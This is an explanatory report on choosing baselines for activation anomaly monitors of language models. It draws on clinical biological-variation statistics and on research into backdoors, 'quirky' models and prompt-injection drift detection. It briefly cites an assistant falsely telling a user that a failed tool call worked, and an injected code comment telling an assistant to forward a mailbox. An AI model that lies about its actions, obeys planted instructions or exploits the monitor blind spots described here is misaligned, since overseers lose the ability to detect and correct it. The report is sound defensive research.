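# Choosing a baseline for activation-based anomaly monitors

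## What activation monitors measure and what a baseline is

A large language model computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, as it turns input text into output text. An activation monitor reads some of these values while the model runs. An anomaly monitor compares each new reading with a record of activations from normal operation, called the baseline, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. The baseline can come from all the traffic of a service, from one kind of task, from one user, or from a second reading of the same input. The same reading can look ordinary against one baseline and very strange against another.

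Companies that run models favor activation monitors mainly because they need little extra computation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that the model computes the activations anyway, so the monitor only adds some arithmetic. Monitors can also act earlier than a filter on the output text, which has to wait for the problematic words to appear. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running monitors on live services, points out that activations exist while the model is still processing its input, so a monitor can stop a reply before it produces those words.

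### Activations, layers and token positions

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. This vector is called an activation. Most monitors read the residual stream, which is the running sum of all previous layers' outputs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses four base models whose vectors hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers each. A 500-token email produces 20,000 such vectors in a 40-layer model, and whoever builds the monitor has to choose which ones to keep.

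Monitors differ in which tokens' activations they use. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take one vector per token from a single layer near the middle of Google's model. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, read only the final token of the model's reply. On long inputs, averaging dilutes a signal that sits in a few tokens, so Kramár and colleagues built monitors that keep the highest-scoring token.

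What a monitor can detect also depends on the layer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for signs that a model knew the right answer. They found little signal in early layers and more dependable results in middle layers than in late ones. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that a trigger in the input later sets off. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the backdoor signal in the middle layers of Llama-3 but the late layers of Gemma-2. A baseline is therefore specific to one model, one choice of layers and one rule for picking tokens, and comparing a new activation with it is meaningful only if all three match.

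### From a vector to an anomaly score

An anomaly score is a number that grows with the distance between an activation and the baseline. The obvious candidate is the straight-line distance from the average normal activation. It works badly, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a step that means nothing in one direction may be extraordinary in another. The Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, corrects for this:

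D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new activation, and μ is the mean activation over the reference sample, the set of examples presumed normal and used to compute the baseline. Σ is the covariance matrix of the sample's activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences along directions where normal activations vary a lot and magnifies them along directions where they hardly vary.

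Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose one coordinate rises with the amount of code in a text and the other with how technical the user's request is. In normal traffic the two rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Write a and b for the two readings, each in standard deviations from its own mean. The formula then reduces to

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

and three readings come out as follows. The last column assumes that normal readings follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

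| Reading (a, b) | Each coordinate alone | D | Normal readings farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | ordinary | 1.5 | 31% |
| (1.5, −1.5) | ordinary | 6.7 | about 1 in 6 billion |
| (2.5, 2.5) | unusual | 2.6 | 4% |

A monitor that checked each coordinate separately would pass the second reading. Many normal inputs contain that much code, and many come with a request that plain, but almost none combine the two. Doctors face the same problem with pairs of blood tests. *Normocalcemic Hyperparathyroidism*, a study of calcium and parathyroid hormone, treats a patient as an outlier when the squared distance exceeds 7.378, a limit that 2.5% of a normal population would exceed. The second reading, at 45, is far above that limit. The third, at 6.6, is below it, even though each of its coordinates is beyond the 1.96 standard deviations that *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference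 Interval Methods* gives as the limit for a single test.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which makes normal distances larger. The average squared distance of a normal point equals the number of dimensions, so an ordinary activation of 4,096 numbers has a distance of about 64. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other normal inputs. The covariance matrix also grows, to more than eight million distinct entries for 4,096 dimensions, and some monitors simplify it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, which scores the change from one layer to the next, keeps only the standard deviation of each coordinate within a layer, on the reasoning that the clearest anomalies appear in coordinates that vary little in normal use. That may well be right for backdoors, but in the example above this simplification gives the first two readings the same score,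 2.1, so the score no longer reveals the anomaly.

### Detectors and probes

An anomaly detector learns only from normal examples, whereas a supervised probe learns from labelled normal and anomalous examples. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on prompts labelled as cyberattacks or as harmless, and their findings fed into the misuse monitors that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini. The simplest kind of probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. As Tsatsos observes, its score therefore depends only on movement along one direction, and movement at right angles to that direction doesn't change it, however large. The Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, responds to movement in every direction.

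The probe is usually the better tool for a harm that somebody has already labelled. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it beat their detectors by roughly 0.04 to 0.08 AUROC (a measure defined below) on models of eight billion parameters or more. The argument for detectors is that they may catch failures nobody has labelled. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In a safety classifier's training data, every call the assistant makes to an outside tool succeeds, and every conversation with such a call is labelled "safe". Later a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The classifier has learned that tool calls are safe, so it labels the lie safe too. A detector can still register that the reference sample contained no error message of this kind. Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete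 empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that if anyone had labels for such cases, the task would become ordinary supervised learning.

An alarm means only that an input is unfamiliar, and most unfamiliar inputs are harmless. Chen and colleagues warn that benign inputs score high whenever the reference sample contains too few similar inputs. It is easier to forget that harmful activity counts as normal if it was already common in the reference sample.

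Much of this research grew out of a proposal Paul Christiano (2022) made for the Alignment Research Center in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In a set of trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. In a new case, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, and the goal is to tell whether it does so for the normal reason or because a thief has tampered with the cameras. On this view, the anomaly lies in how the model handles an input, and the input itself may look ordinary. One drawback Christiano noted is that if nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted cases, a clever new defence of the diamond may look as abnormal as tampering.

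It has proved hard to turn "the normal reason" into something a computer can check. In practice, researchers mostly measure distances between activations, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that more mechanistic methods did not consistently do better. However, a large distance may come from unusual processing or just from an unusual input. Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly for "Alice". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that detectors were partly just detecting the name, so they spread each role over sixteen names. Detection became harder on nearly every task.

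### False positives, recall and AUROC

A monitor raises an alarm when an input's score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that exceed the threshold, and recall is the share of anomalous inputs that do. Recall is informative only alongside the false positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Feng and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that 1% of a separate set of safe conversations score above it, then count how many unsafe conversations do.

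AUROC summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random anomalous input scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two anomalous ones score 3.5 and 5, the anomalous input scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. An alarm that flags scores above 3 catches both anomalies but also flags a quarter of the normal inputs. Raising the threshold to 4 removes the false alarm but misses one of the anomalies.

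Mallen and colleagues report AUROC to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold, but they note that anyone who deploys a detector must pick one, based on how harmful each kind of error would be. A detector with a high AUROC can still have low recall at the chosen threshold. On Llama 3 8B, the plain Mahalanobis detector that Chen and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.913 but a recall of 41% at a 5% false positive rate.

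When anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is low. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day and 100 of them are anomalous. With a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 50%, the monitor raises about 10,050 alarms, of which 50 are real. The 1% is also an average over the set of normal inputs the operator used to measure it. A small group of normal inputs inside that set, or missing from it, can have a far higher rate without anyone noticing.

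### One email, four baselines

A company might sell a general assistant that customers use to write software, translate and, through a plug-in, handle their email. If one customer, an accountant, asks for a summary of a supplier's message that contains forty lines of Python, whether the resulting activation is anomalous depends on what the monitor compares it with. The outcomes below are expectations based on the logic of each comparison.

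A population-wide baseline pools all normal traffic. Programmers send code to this assistant all day, so the accountant's message probably falls in a region with many other messages and gets a low score.

With a per-task baseline, the monitor compares the message only with other inputs of the same kind, in this case email summaries. It can identify the kind from a label, such as the plug-in's name, or by clustering, which groups activations that lie close together. The score goes up because few emails contain forty lines of Python.

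A per-user baseline comes from this accountant's own earlier activity, which may include no code. The score is high again, but the same message in a programmer's inbox would score low. The monitor must track which user each activation belongs to, because the software that serves large models processes many requests in one pass and, as *Undercurrent* explains, the position of each request changes at every step.

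A per-input baseline compares the activation with a matched counterpart from the same input, rather than with other people's messages or past activity. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the activation recorded when the model has processed only the user's request from the one recorded when it has also processed the outside document. Code that the assistant only has to summarise should leave the task mostly unchanged, but a comment in the code that tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox should change it substantially. The counterpart can also come from a second model, such as an earlier version, that processes the same message.

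Abdelnabi and colleagues trained their classifier on both clean and poisoned documents, so it is a supervised probe that takes activation differences as input. Choosing a baseline is therefore separate from choosing between a detector and a probe.

### Kinds of anomaly

The email with code in it illustrates one of the six kinds of surprise discussed below. A single event can belong to more than one kind.

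- A user departs from their own past. The accountant's account starts asking how to scan a network for weak passwords, perhaps because somebody else has got hold of it.
- A user was unusual from the start. Someone opens an account in order to write malware and does nothing else with it, so that each request resembles the one before.
- A group is benign but rare. Feng and colleagues represent it with harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, a language that their detector's reference sample lacked.
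- An input is unusual only for its task. The forty lines of Python belong here: common in the traffic as a whole, rare in email summaries.
- A trigger sets off a hidden behaviour. The input may look like thousands of others apart from one word, while the model processes it differently, as with a backdoor or the "Bob" prompts.
- All traffic shifts at once. A new feature brings in new kinds of request, or the company replaces the model. Tsatsos compared base models with successors trained on another model's reasoning and found that activations for the same prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical direction. After such a replacement every user's activations move on the same day, though no user has changed anything.

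## Measuring variation between and within groups

Whether a baseline can reveal an anomaly depends on how much normal activations vary and why. A record of the accountant's own activity adds little to a record of all traffic if the accountant's messages differ from one another about as much as they differ from a programmer's. It adds a great deal if the accountant sends nearly the same kind of message every day while other users send something quite different. Before building a monitor, an operator can check this by measuring how much of the normal variation lies between tasks, between users, and within one user's activity.

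Most of the method below comes from clinical laboratories, which have long measured variation between and within groups for blood tests. The arithmetic applies to any number that varies in this way, including an anomaly score. The accompanying rules of thumb are based on experience with blood tests and have not been tested on activations.

### How laboratories decide what is normal

Laboratories usually print a reference interval next to a blood test result so that the doctor can see whether the result is typical of healthy people. They build the interval according to EP28, a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) titled *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (Horowitz, 2010), which CLSI reaffirmed without changes in 2020. The laboratory recruits healthy people who meet written criteria, takes one sample from each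 under controlled conditions and removes outliers. It then cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results, as Coskun, Zarepour and Zarrabi (2023) describe in *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules*. The remaining 95% form the interval, so one healthy person in twenty falls outside it by design.

The customary minimum is 120 people, the number that CLSI's *Verification of Reference Intervals in the Medical Laboratory Implementation Guide* gives for a standard study. *Reference intervals of hematological parameters in the Chilean adult population* places the lower limit at rank 0.025(n + 1) and the upper limit at rank 0.975(n + 1). With 120 people, the limits are about the third-lowest and third-highest results, so two or three unusual people can move a limit. Laboratories need 120 people to state a 90% confidence interval for each limit, which is the reason for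 the minimum according to *Starting Age for Screening Metabolic Dysfunction‐Associated Steatotic Liver Disease in Children*. If the rule applies to activations at all, it should count users rather than messages, because 120 messages from one accountant give information about only that accountant.

The interval describes people in general, so a result inside it can still be abnormal for the patient. The biochemist Callum Fraser gives a small data set that shows this in *Biological Variation Data for setting Quality Specifications*. Four apparently healthy people gave blood on six days, and a laboratory measured their iron and creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove) in micromoles per litre.

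| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, range | 80–86 | 120–130 | 91–97 | 138–146 |
| Creatinine, mean | 83 | 126 | 94 | 142 |
| Iron, range | 8–22 | 9–27 | 11–27 | 10–25 |
| Iron, mean | 14.7 | 19.2 | 19.5 | 17.0 |

Suppose person 1's creatinine rose to 120. This would not stand out in the pooled data from all four people, because person 2 had the same result on the third day. But it would be 37 above person 1's usual level, and person 1 never varied from that level by more than 3 in six days. For iron, by contrast, the four people's ranges overlap almost completely, so person 1's own record adds little to the pooled one.

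Most blood tests resemble creatinine in this respect, according to Fraser's *Biological variation and reference (normal) values* (2005). The article also describes a larger creatinine study, of 27 elderly people, in which each person's results took up only a small part of the reference interval. A few people's results were so close to a limit that ordinary fluctuation moved them from "normal" to "abnormal" and back.

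### The index of individuality

In 1974 the statistician Eugene Harris turned this observation into a ratio. The argument starts from what makes a population interval wide. Each person's results fluctuate around a personal level, the set point, and different people have different set points. The measuring instrument adds some noise. If the three sources are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = analytical variance + within-person variance + between-person variance

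All three widen the population interval. But when one person falls ill, the change only has to stand out from that person's own fluctuation and from the instrument's noise. The differences between people make the interval wider without helping anyone to judge whether this patient has changed. Harris therefore compared the variation that a personal record would still contain with the variation that it would remove:

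index of individuality = √(CV_A² + CV_I²) / CV_G

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The subscripts stand for analytical, within-individual and between-individual (group) variation. A low index means that each person's values vary little compared with the differences between people.

Fraser's creatinine figures are enough to calculate the index, which is the within-person standard deviation divided by the between-person one. Person 1's six results deviate from their mean of 83 by 3, −2, −1, 1, −3 and 2, and the squares of these deviations sum to 28. The sums for the other three people are 64, 38 and 50, for a total of 180. Dividing by 20 (24 results minus the four means estimated from them) gives a within-person variance of 9, which includes the instrument's noise, and a standard deviation of 3.0. The variance of the four personal means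 is 752.9. Within-person variation contributes 9/6 = 1.5 of this, because each mean is an average of six results. Subtracting it gives a between-person variance of 751.4 and a standard deviation of 27.4. The index is therefore 3.0/27.4, or about 0.11.

For iron, the same steps give a within-person variance of 30.5. The four personal means have a variance of 5.0, while fluctuation alone is expected to produce 30.5/6 = 5.1, so the estimated between-person variance is slightly below zero. Such an estimate is usually treated as zero, which leaves the index with no upper limit. The data from these four people therefore show no individuality to exploit, though data from more people might.

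By convention, a population interval is of little use for detecting change when the index is below 0.6 and works well when it is above 1.4. The formula for total variance implies that a population interval is √(1 + 1/index²) times as wide as a personal interval around a perfectly known set point. This ratio falls smoothly as the index rises, from 1.9 at 0.6 to 1.2 at 1.4, so neither cut-off marks an abrupt change.

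The table below gives published figures for three tests, with variation in percent. The creatinine values come from Fraser's 2005 article. The others come from *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* (2026), for which Sufrate-Vergara, Moreno-Parro and colleagues took weekly samples from 26 healthy volunteers and 18 dialysis patients for twelve weeks. Both publications leave analytical variance out of the index, so the last column adds it. For creatinine, that column uses the 1.1% that *The EuBIVAS Project* (2017), a European study, found with one common method.

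| Test | Within-person | Between-person | Index as published | Index with analytical variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 4.3 | 18.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Potassium, healthy people | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Sodium, healthy people | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Potassium, dialysis patients | 6.8 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Measurement noise can raise the index a good deal. It moves potassium in healthy people from the middle band to above 1.4, because the instrument varied almost as much as the people did. An older creatinine method, with an analytical variation of 4.4%, would raise the creatinine index from 0.24 to 0.34. The index also depends on the population as well as the test, as the two rows for potassium show. It is also a rough number. When Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues analysed the healthy volunteers' potassium with a second statistical method, which required discarding outliers,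 the index was 1.9 instead of 1.3.

The index is published in two forms, one the inverse of the other, so anyone who looks up a value should check which form it uses. Flatland, Baral and Freeman (2020), in *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, recommend the inverse ratio for veterinary medicine because they find it more intuitive for a high number to mean high individuality. Their cut-offs are 1.67 and 0.7, which are 1/0.6 and 1/1.4. *Biological variation of baseline serum cortisol concentration in healthy dogs, part 2* also uses the inverse ratio. An index of 0.5 favours a personal baseline under Harris's definition and a population baseline under the veterinary one. This report always puts within-person variation in the numerator.

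### What the index means for detection

Suppose a monitor gives each input a score. Users' set points have a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and each user's scores have a Gaussian distribution around their set point with a standard deviation of 1. The index is 1/2 = 0.5, a little below Harris's lower cut-off. An anomaly in a user's activity, such as a stranger taking over the account, then adds 3 to the score. The operator flags only high scores and accepts a false positive rate of 1%, which puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the baseline's mean.

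With a population-wide baseline, the standard deviation is √(2² + 1²) = 2.24, so the threshold is 5.20. Affected users' scores have the same spread around a mean of 3. The threshold is 2.20 (0.98 standard deviations) above that mean, so 16% of their scores exceed it.

With a perfectly known per-user baseline, the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is 2.33 above the user's set point. After the shift, the scores are centred 3 above the set point and 75% of them exceed the threshold, so recall is more than four times as high at the same false positive rate. This is the best case, because a real monitor has to estimate the set point from limited history.

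The 16% is an average over users with different set points. For someone whose set point is 0, the population threshold catches 1.4% of shifted scores. For someone whose set point is 4, it catches 96%, but it also flags 11% of that person's normal scores. About three quarters of all false alarms come from the 2.3% of users whose set points are above 4.

*The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999) points out that the index has no effect on the share of people whom a population interval classifies as ill, provided that the illness shifts the result by a fixed amount and the doctor takes one sample. If we swap the two standard deviations in the example, so that set points vary by 1 and each user's scores by 2, the index rises from 0.5 to 2. The total standard deviation is still 2.24 and the population-wide baseline's recall is still 16%, but the personal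 baseline's recall falls from 75% to 20%. So the index measures how much an operator can gain by using a personal baseline. Whether the population-wide baseline is good enough on its own depends on the size of the shift relative to the total variation, which the operator has to check separately.

The same article finds that the index matters a great deal when a doctor repeats a test to confirm an abnormal result. For a monitor, this would mean checking a flagged user's next input against the same population threshold. With an index of 0.5, about 38% of false alarms recur on the second input, because most of them come from users who always score high. With an index of 2, only about 3% recur. The second check also discards many real detections, keeping 62% of them with an index of 0.5 and 24% with an index of 2. Requiring two alarms in a row is therefore a poor way to remove false positives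 when users differ strongly from one another.

### The user who was unusual from the start

A per-user baseline detects only changes from a user's usual scores, so it cannot detect a user whose scores have always been high. Suppose a user opened an account to write malware and has scored 3 units above the average user since the first day. The per-user baseline centres on that level and flags 1% of this user's scores, as it would for anyone else.

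The population-wide baseline does hardly better in this case, flagging 1.4% of this user's scores. A set point of 3 is only 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and about 7% of normal users have set points at least that high, so the score doesn't distinguish the malware author from them. But if the user had scored 6 units above average from the start, the population-wide baseline would flag 79% of the scores, while the personal one would still flag 1%.

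Dialysis patients are a close parallel in medicine. In the study by Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues, most of them had potassium above the upper reference limit in all or nearly all of their samples. The researchers see this as an argument for personal intervals. It is a good argument for doctors, who already know that these patients have failing kidneys and want to know whether this week is worse than last week. The operator of a monitor doesn't already know which users are malicious. A personal baseline built from a malicious user's history includes the malice in that user's normal state, so detecting it requires a comparison with other users.

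### Estimating the components for activations

A snapshot of traffic with one input per user is enough for a population-wide baseline, but it cannot show how much of the spread comes from differences between users. *Assay performance verification and reference interval establishment for PIVKA-II* notes that, for blood tests, separating the components of variation takes repeated measurements at several points in time. The standard tool is a nested analysis of variance, which treats the data as groups within groups and estimates how much each level adds to the variation of the level below.

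Laboratories nest repeated measurements within samples and samples within people. A service could nest readings within inputs, inputs within users and users within tasks. Suppose an operator picks 8 tasks, 15 users for each task and 6 inputs from each user, and reads each input twice. That makes 1,440 scores. For each level, the analysis produces a mean square, which is the sum of squared deviations at that level divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. Each mean square also contains the variation from all the levels below, so the operator subtracts the mean square of the next level down and divides by the number of readings in each group. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

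| Source of variation | Mean square | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 469.8 | (469.8 − 19.8) / 180 | 2.5 |
| Users with the same task | 19.8 | (19.8 − 1.8) / 12 | 1.5 |
| Inputs from the same user | 1.8 | (1.8 − 0.2) / 2 | 0.8 |
| Readings of the same input | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first two rows add up to a between-user variance of 4 and the last two to a within-user variance of 1, as in the detection example. Most of the variance between users comes from differences in their tasks. A per-task baseline would have a standard deviation of √2.5 = 1.58 and catch 33% of the shifts, about twice as many as the population-wide baseline, without any record of who sent what. Laboratories make separate intervals for men and women for the same reason. Among users with the same task, the index is 0.82, in the middle band, so the case for personal baselines is weaker than the overall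 0.5 suggests.

To estimate the lowest level of variation, a laboratory measures each blood sample twice and divides the sum of the squared differences by twice the number of pairs. *Evaluation of method performance for oxidative stress biomarkers in urine* sets out this formula for analytical variance. But running the same text through a model twice gives almost exactly the same activations, so this component would be close to zero. Changing something that ought not to matter, such as the wording of the request, is more informative. If the monitor reads the end of the model's reply, the operator can have the model write a second reply to the same message.

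Real users also switch between tasks, whereas a nested design assigns each user to only one. The accountant may summarise emails in the morning and translate contracts in the afternoon. Entering the accountant twice, once under each task, keeps the arithmetic simple but hides whether the same people stand out in everything they do. To find out, operators can use a model with crossed effects, in which user and task each have their own variance. They can fit it by restricted maximum likelihood, which Flatland and colleagues list as an alternative to nested analysis of variance. This method also copes with unequal numbers of inputs.

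The timing of samples also affects the result. Flatland and colleagues warn that blood samples taken close together resemble one another, which makes within-person variation look too small, and they recommend regular intervals. Messages from one conversation surely have the same problem, and it is probably worse. If an operator takes all six inputs from one afternoon, the index will be too low and personal baselines will look better than they are. Veterinary guidelines suggest sampling 10 to 15 animals weekly for at least four to six weeks. That may be a reasonable pattern for a pilot study of users, though nobody derived it for that purpose.

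A study with few groups can't estimate the variance between them precisely. With only eight tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the task variance of 2.5 in the table runs from about 1 to about 11, and more inputs from the same tasks would barely narrow it. The same is true of blood studies with few people. Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues studied potassium in 25 healthy volunteers and, despite more than 500 measurements, could only place the between-person variation between 2.0% and 4.6%.

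Service logs are a cheaper source of data than a designed study. *Data science applied to the assessment of biological variation estimates* (Marques-Garcia, Nieto-Librero and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to estimate the components of variation from results that hospitals had already stored. The estimates agree well with those from designed studies, but the researchers found only five publications, and none reported whether the patients were in a steady state. Stored hospital results also include results from sick people, much as service logs include misuse.

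Marques-Garcia and colleagues name three assumptions behind the classical analysis: the data follow a Gaussian distribution, everyone fluctuates by the same amount, and nobody is drifting. Users could easily violate all three. Equal fluctuation seems the least plausible, because one customer may run the same script every hour while another asks about whatever comes to mind. This assumption sometimes fails in medicine too. Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues divided the spread of their patients' individual variation by its average. The result should have been below 21.3% in a homogeneous group, but for potassium in dialysis patients it was 45.7%. When users differ this way, a monitor that applies the average within-user variation to everybody will raise too many alarms for users who vary a lot and miss real changes in steady ones.

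The idea of a set point comes from medicine. The body actively regulates substances such as sodium, so a person's results have a level to which they return. Nothing regulates an accountant's requests, so a new client or the end of the tax year can change them permanently. Coskun and colleagues define a set point more loosely, as the mean of repeated measurements while a person is in a steady state, and this definition might suit users better. An operator would still have to check from the data that such steady periods exist and last long enough to be useful.

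### One index for each direction

Users' activations may differ greatly in one direction and hardly at all in another, and a single index for the whole vector averages over this. For example, one direction might follow the language of a message and another its length. If the standard deviation in the language direction is 3 between users and 0.5 within a user, the index is 0.17. If the figures are reversed in the length direction, the index there is 6. Adding the variances over both directions gives 9.25 within users and 9.25 between them, so the combined index is 1. A personal baseline is far better for detecting a change of language and almost worthless for detecting a change of length, but someone who saw only the combined index would conclude that the choice of baseline hardly matters.

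For a direction given by a vector w, the index is

index(w) = √(wᵀWw / wᵀBw)

where W is the covariance matrix of activations within users and B is the covariance matrix of the users' set points. Standard deviations replace the coefficients of variation used in medicine. Blood concentrations are always positive, but activations can average close to zero, and then a percentage of the mean is meaningless. Estimating W and B in full would take an enormous number of users, so an operator would more realistically compute the index for a few dozen directions of interest. This is a measurement and no reason to raise a separate alarm in every direction: with 100 independent directions and a 1% false positive rate in each, 63% of normal inputs would set off at least one.

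A linear probe is simpler to analyse, because an analysis of variance on its score gives the index for the one direction it reads. Distance scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, cannot be negative and usually have a long upper tail, so it is sensible to take logarithms first, as clinical researchers often do with skewed results. Distance scores also discard direction. If a user normally sits 3 units to one side of the population mean and suddenly moves to 3 units on the other side, the user has travelled 6 units, but the distance from the mean is still 3. An index computed on that score would miss this movement, which a per-user baseline could detect. The operator should therefore compute the distance score against each candidate baseline and compare how well each one separates normal from shifted inputs.

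## Choosing the examples that define normal

The calculations so far assume a suitable reference sample. To choose one, an operator has to decide which inputs count as normal before measuring how much their scores vary, and a bad decision spoils a per-user baseline as easily as a population-wide one.

A good reference sample meets three requirements. People have reason to trust that its examples are normal. The examples resemble the inputs the monitor will receive in use. They also differ from anomalies only in what makes the anomalies matter, so an incidental difference can't produce a high score. These requirements conflict, mainly because the examples people can check are seldom typical.

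### Trust against resemblance

Suppose the company with the email assistant has its staff read 2,000 conversations and keep those in which the assistant behaved properly. Staff can judge a short summary in their own language within a minute, but they leave out the translation of a forty-page contract because they can't easily judge it. The sample is trustworthy, but long contracts will score high for the same reason as the Swahili conversations mentioned earlier.

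Laboratories face this conflict whenever they recruit healthy volunteers. *refineR* (Ammer, Schützenmeister and colleagues, 2021) describes blood donors and similar volunteers as "super-healthy". *Reference Interval Estimation from Mixed Distributions using Truncation Points* points out that most real patients are considerably older, take prescription drugs and have other illnesses. The handling of the blood can also differ, because volunteers usually give blood at the laboratory, whereas most samples from family doctors have to travel there (Martinez-Sanchez, Marques-Garcia and colleagues, 2020, *Big data and reference intervals*).

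The third requirement is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a contractor writes test attacks and pastes them into an empty chat, while the normal examples come from logs and begin with the plug-in's standard instructions. A detector could separate the two groups perfectly by whether those instructions are present, but it might then miss a real attack that arrives through the plug-in.

The number of trusted examples also matters. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and the sample has 1,000 examples, the sample has no variation in at least 3,097 directions, so its covariance matrix has no inverse. For one of their scores, Johnston and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only the directions in which the trusted examples varied. Such a score can't detect an anomaly in any other direction.

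### Models that answer by two rules

The "quirky" models introduced earlier, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob, are the best test so far of what a reference sample does. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned them on twelve sets of two-choice questions, with a faulty rule for Bob in each. In the addition task, Bob's rule makes the first digit of every sum one too high, so that 12 + 14 gives 36. In the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether negative words such as "not" and "never" appear.

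The researchers estimated the baseline from Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter), and it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95. People can check the answers to easy questions, and an operator may have no other trustworthy examples.

Part of that success may have come from the two specific names, so Johnston and colleagues replaced them with sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like names. Their reference sample contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used the other twelve names from each group. A good detector now had to give low scores to hard questions with new Alice-like names and high scores to equally hard questions with new Bob-like names.

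They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small by current standards, separately for each task. The Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Results varied enormously between tasks, as this selection shows. "Average" is the mean score of all detectors that used only the trusted sample, and "best" is the highest score among them.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
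|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 † | 0.583 † |
| Implies or contradicts | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 † | 0.558 † |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 † | 0.572 † |

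A dagger marks a task on which Llama never learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. These tasks contained hardly any anomaly to detect, so a result near 0.5 on them is not a failure. On sentiment and city population, however, Llama had learned both ways of answering, and most detectors were still close to chance.

On the five arithmetic tasks, the best results were between 0.976 and 1.000. An operator couldn't count on matching them, because Johnston and colleagues could identify the best detector only by knowing which prompts were anomalous, and no detector worked well across all models and tasks.

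The detectors' success depended mostly on how far apart a model's activations for Alice and Bob were. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the two average activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, reported in a progress update that the ratio was lower in Llama than in Mistral. The group called the results discouraging and put the work aside. Calculating the ratio requires labelled anomalies, so an operator can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one.

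### Names and answers as false clues

To isolate the effect of the names, Johnston and colleagues ran the same Mahalanobis detector on Mistral with and without the additional names. The AUROC often fell sharply, and it rose only on modular addition (addition that keeps only the remainder after a division).

The Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive in directions where the sample hardly varies, and a sample with only one name hardly varies in the direction that reflects the name. Suppose the standard deviation in that direction is 0.01 and the name "Bob" moves the activation by 0.5. The name alone puts the activation 50 standard deviations from the mean. If the sample contains several names and the standard deviation is 0.25, the same movement is only 2 standard deviations.

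The remedy was to vary the names in the sample and also to give the normal test prompts names that the sample lacked, so that an unfamiliar name raised normal and anomalous scores alike.

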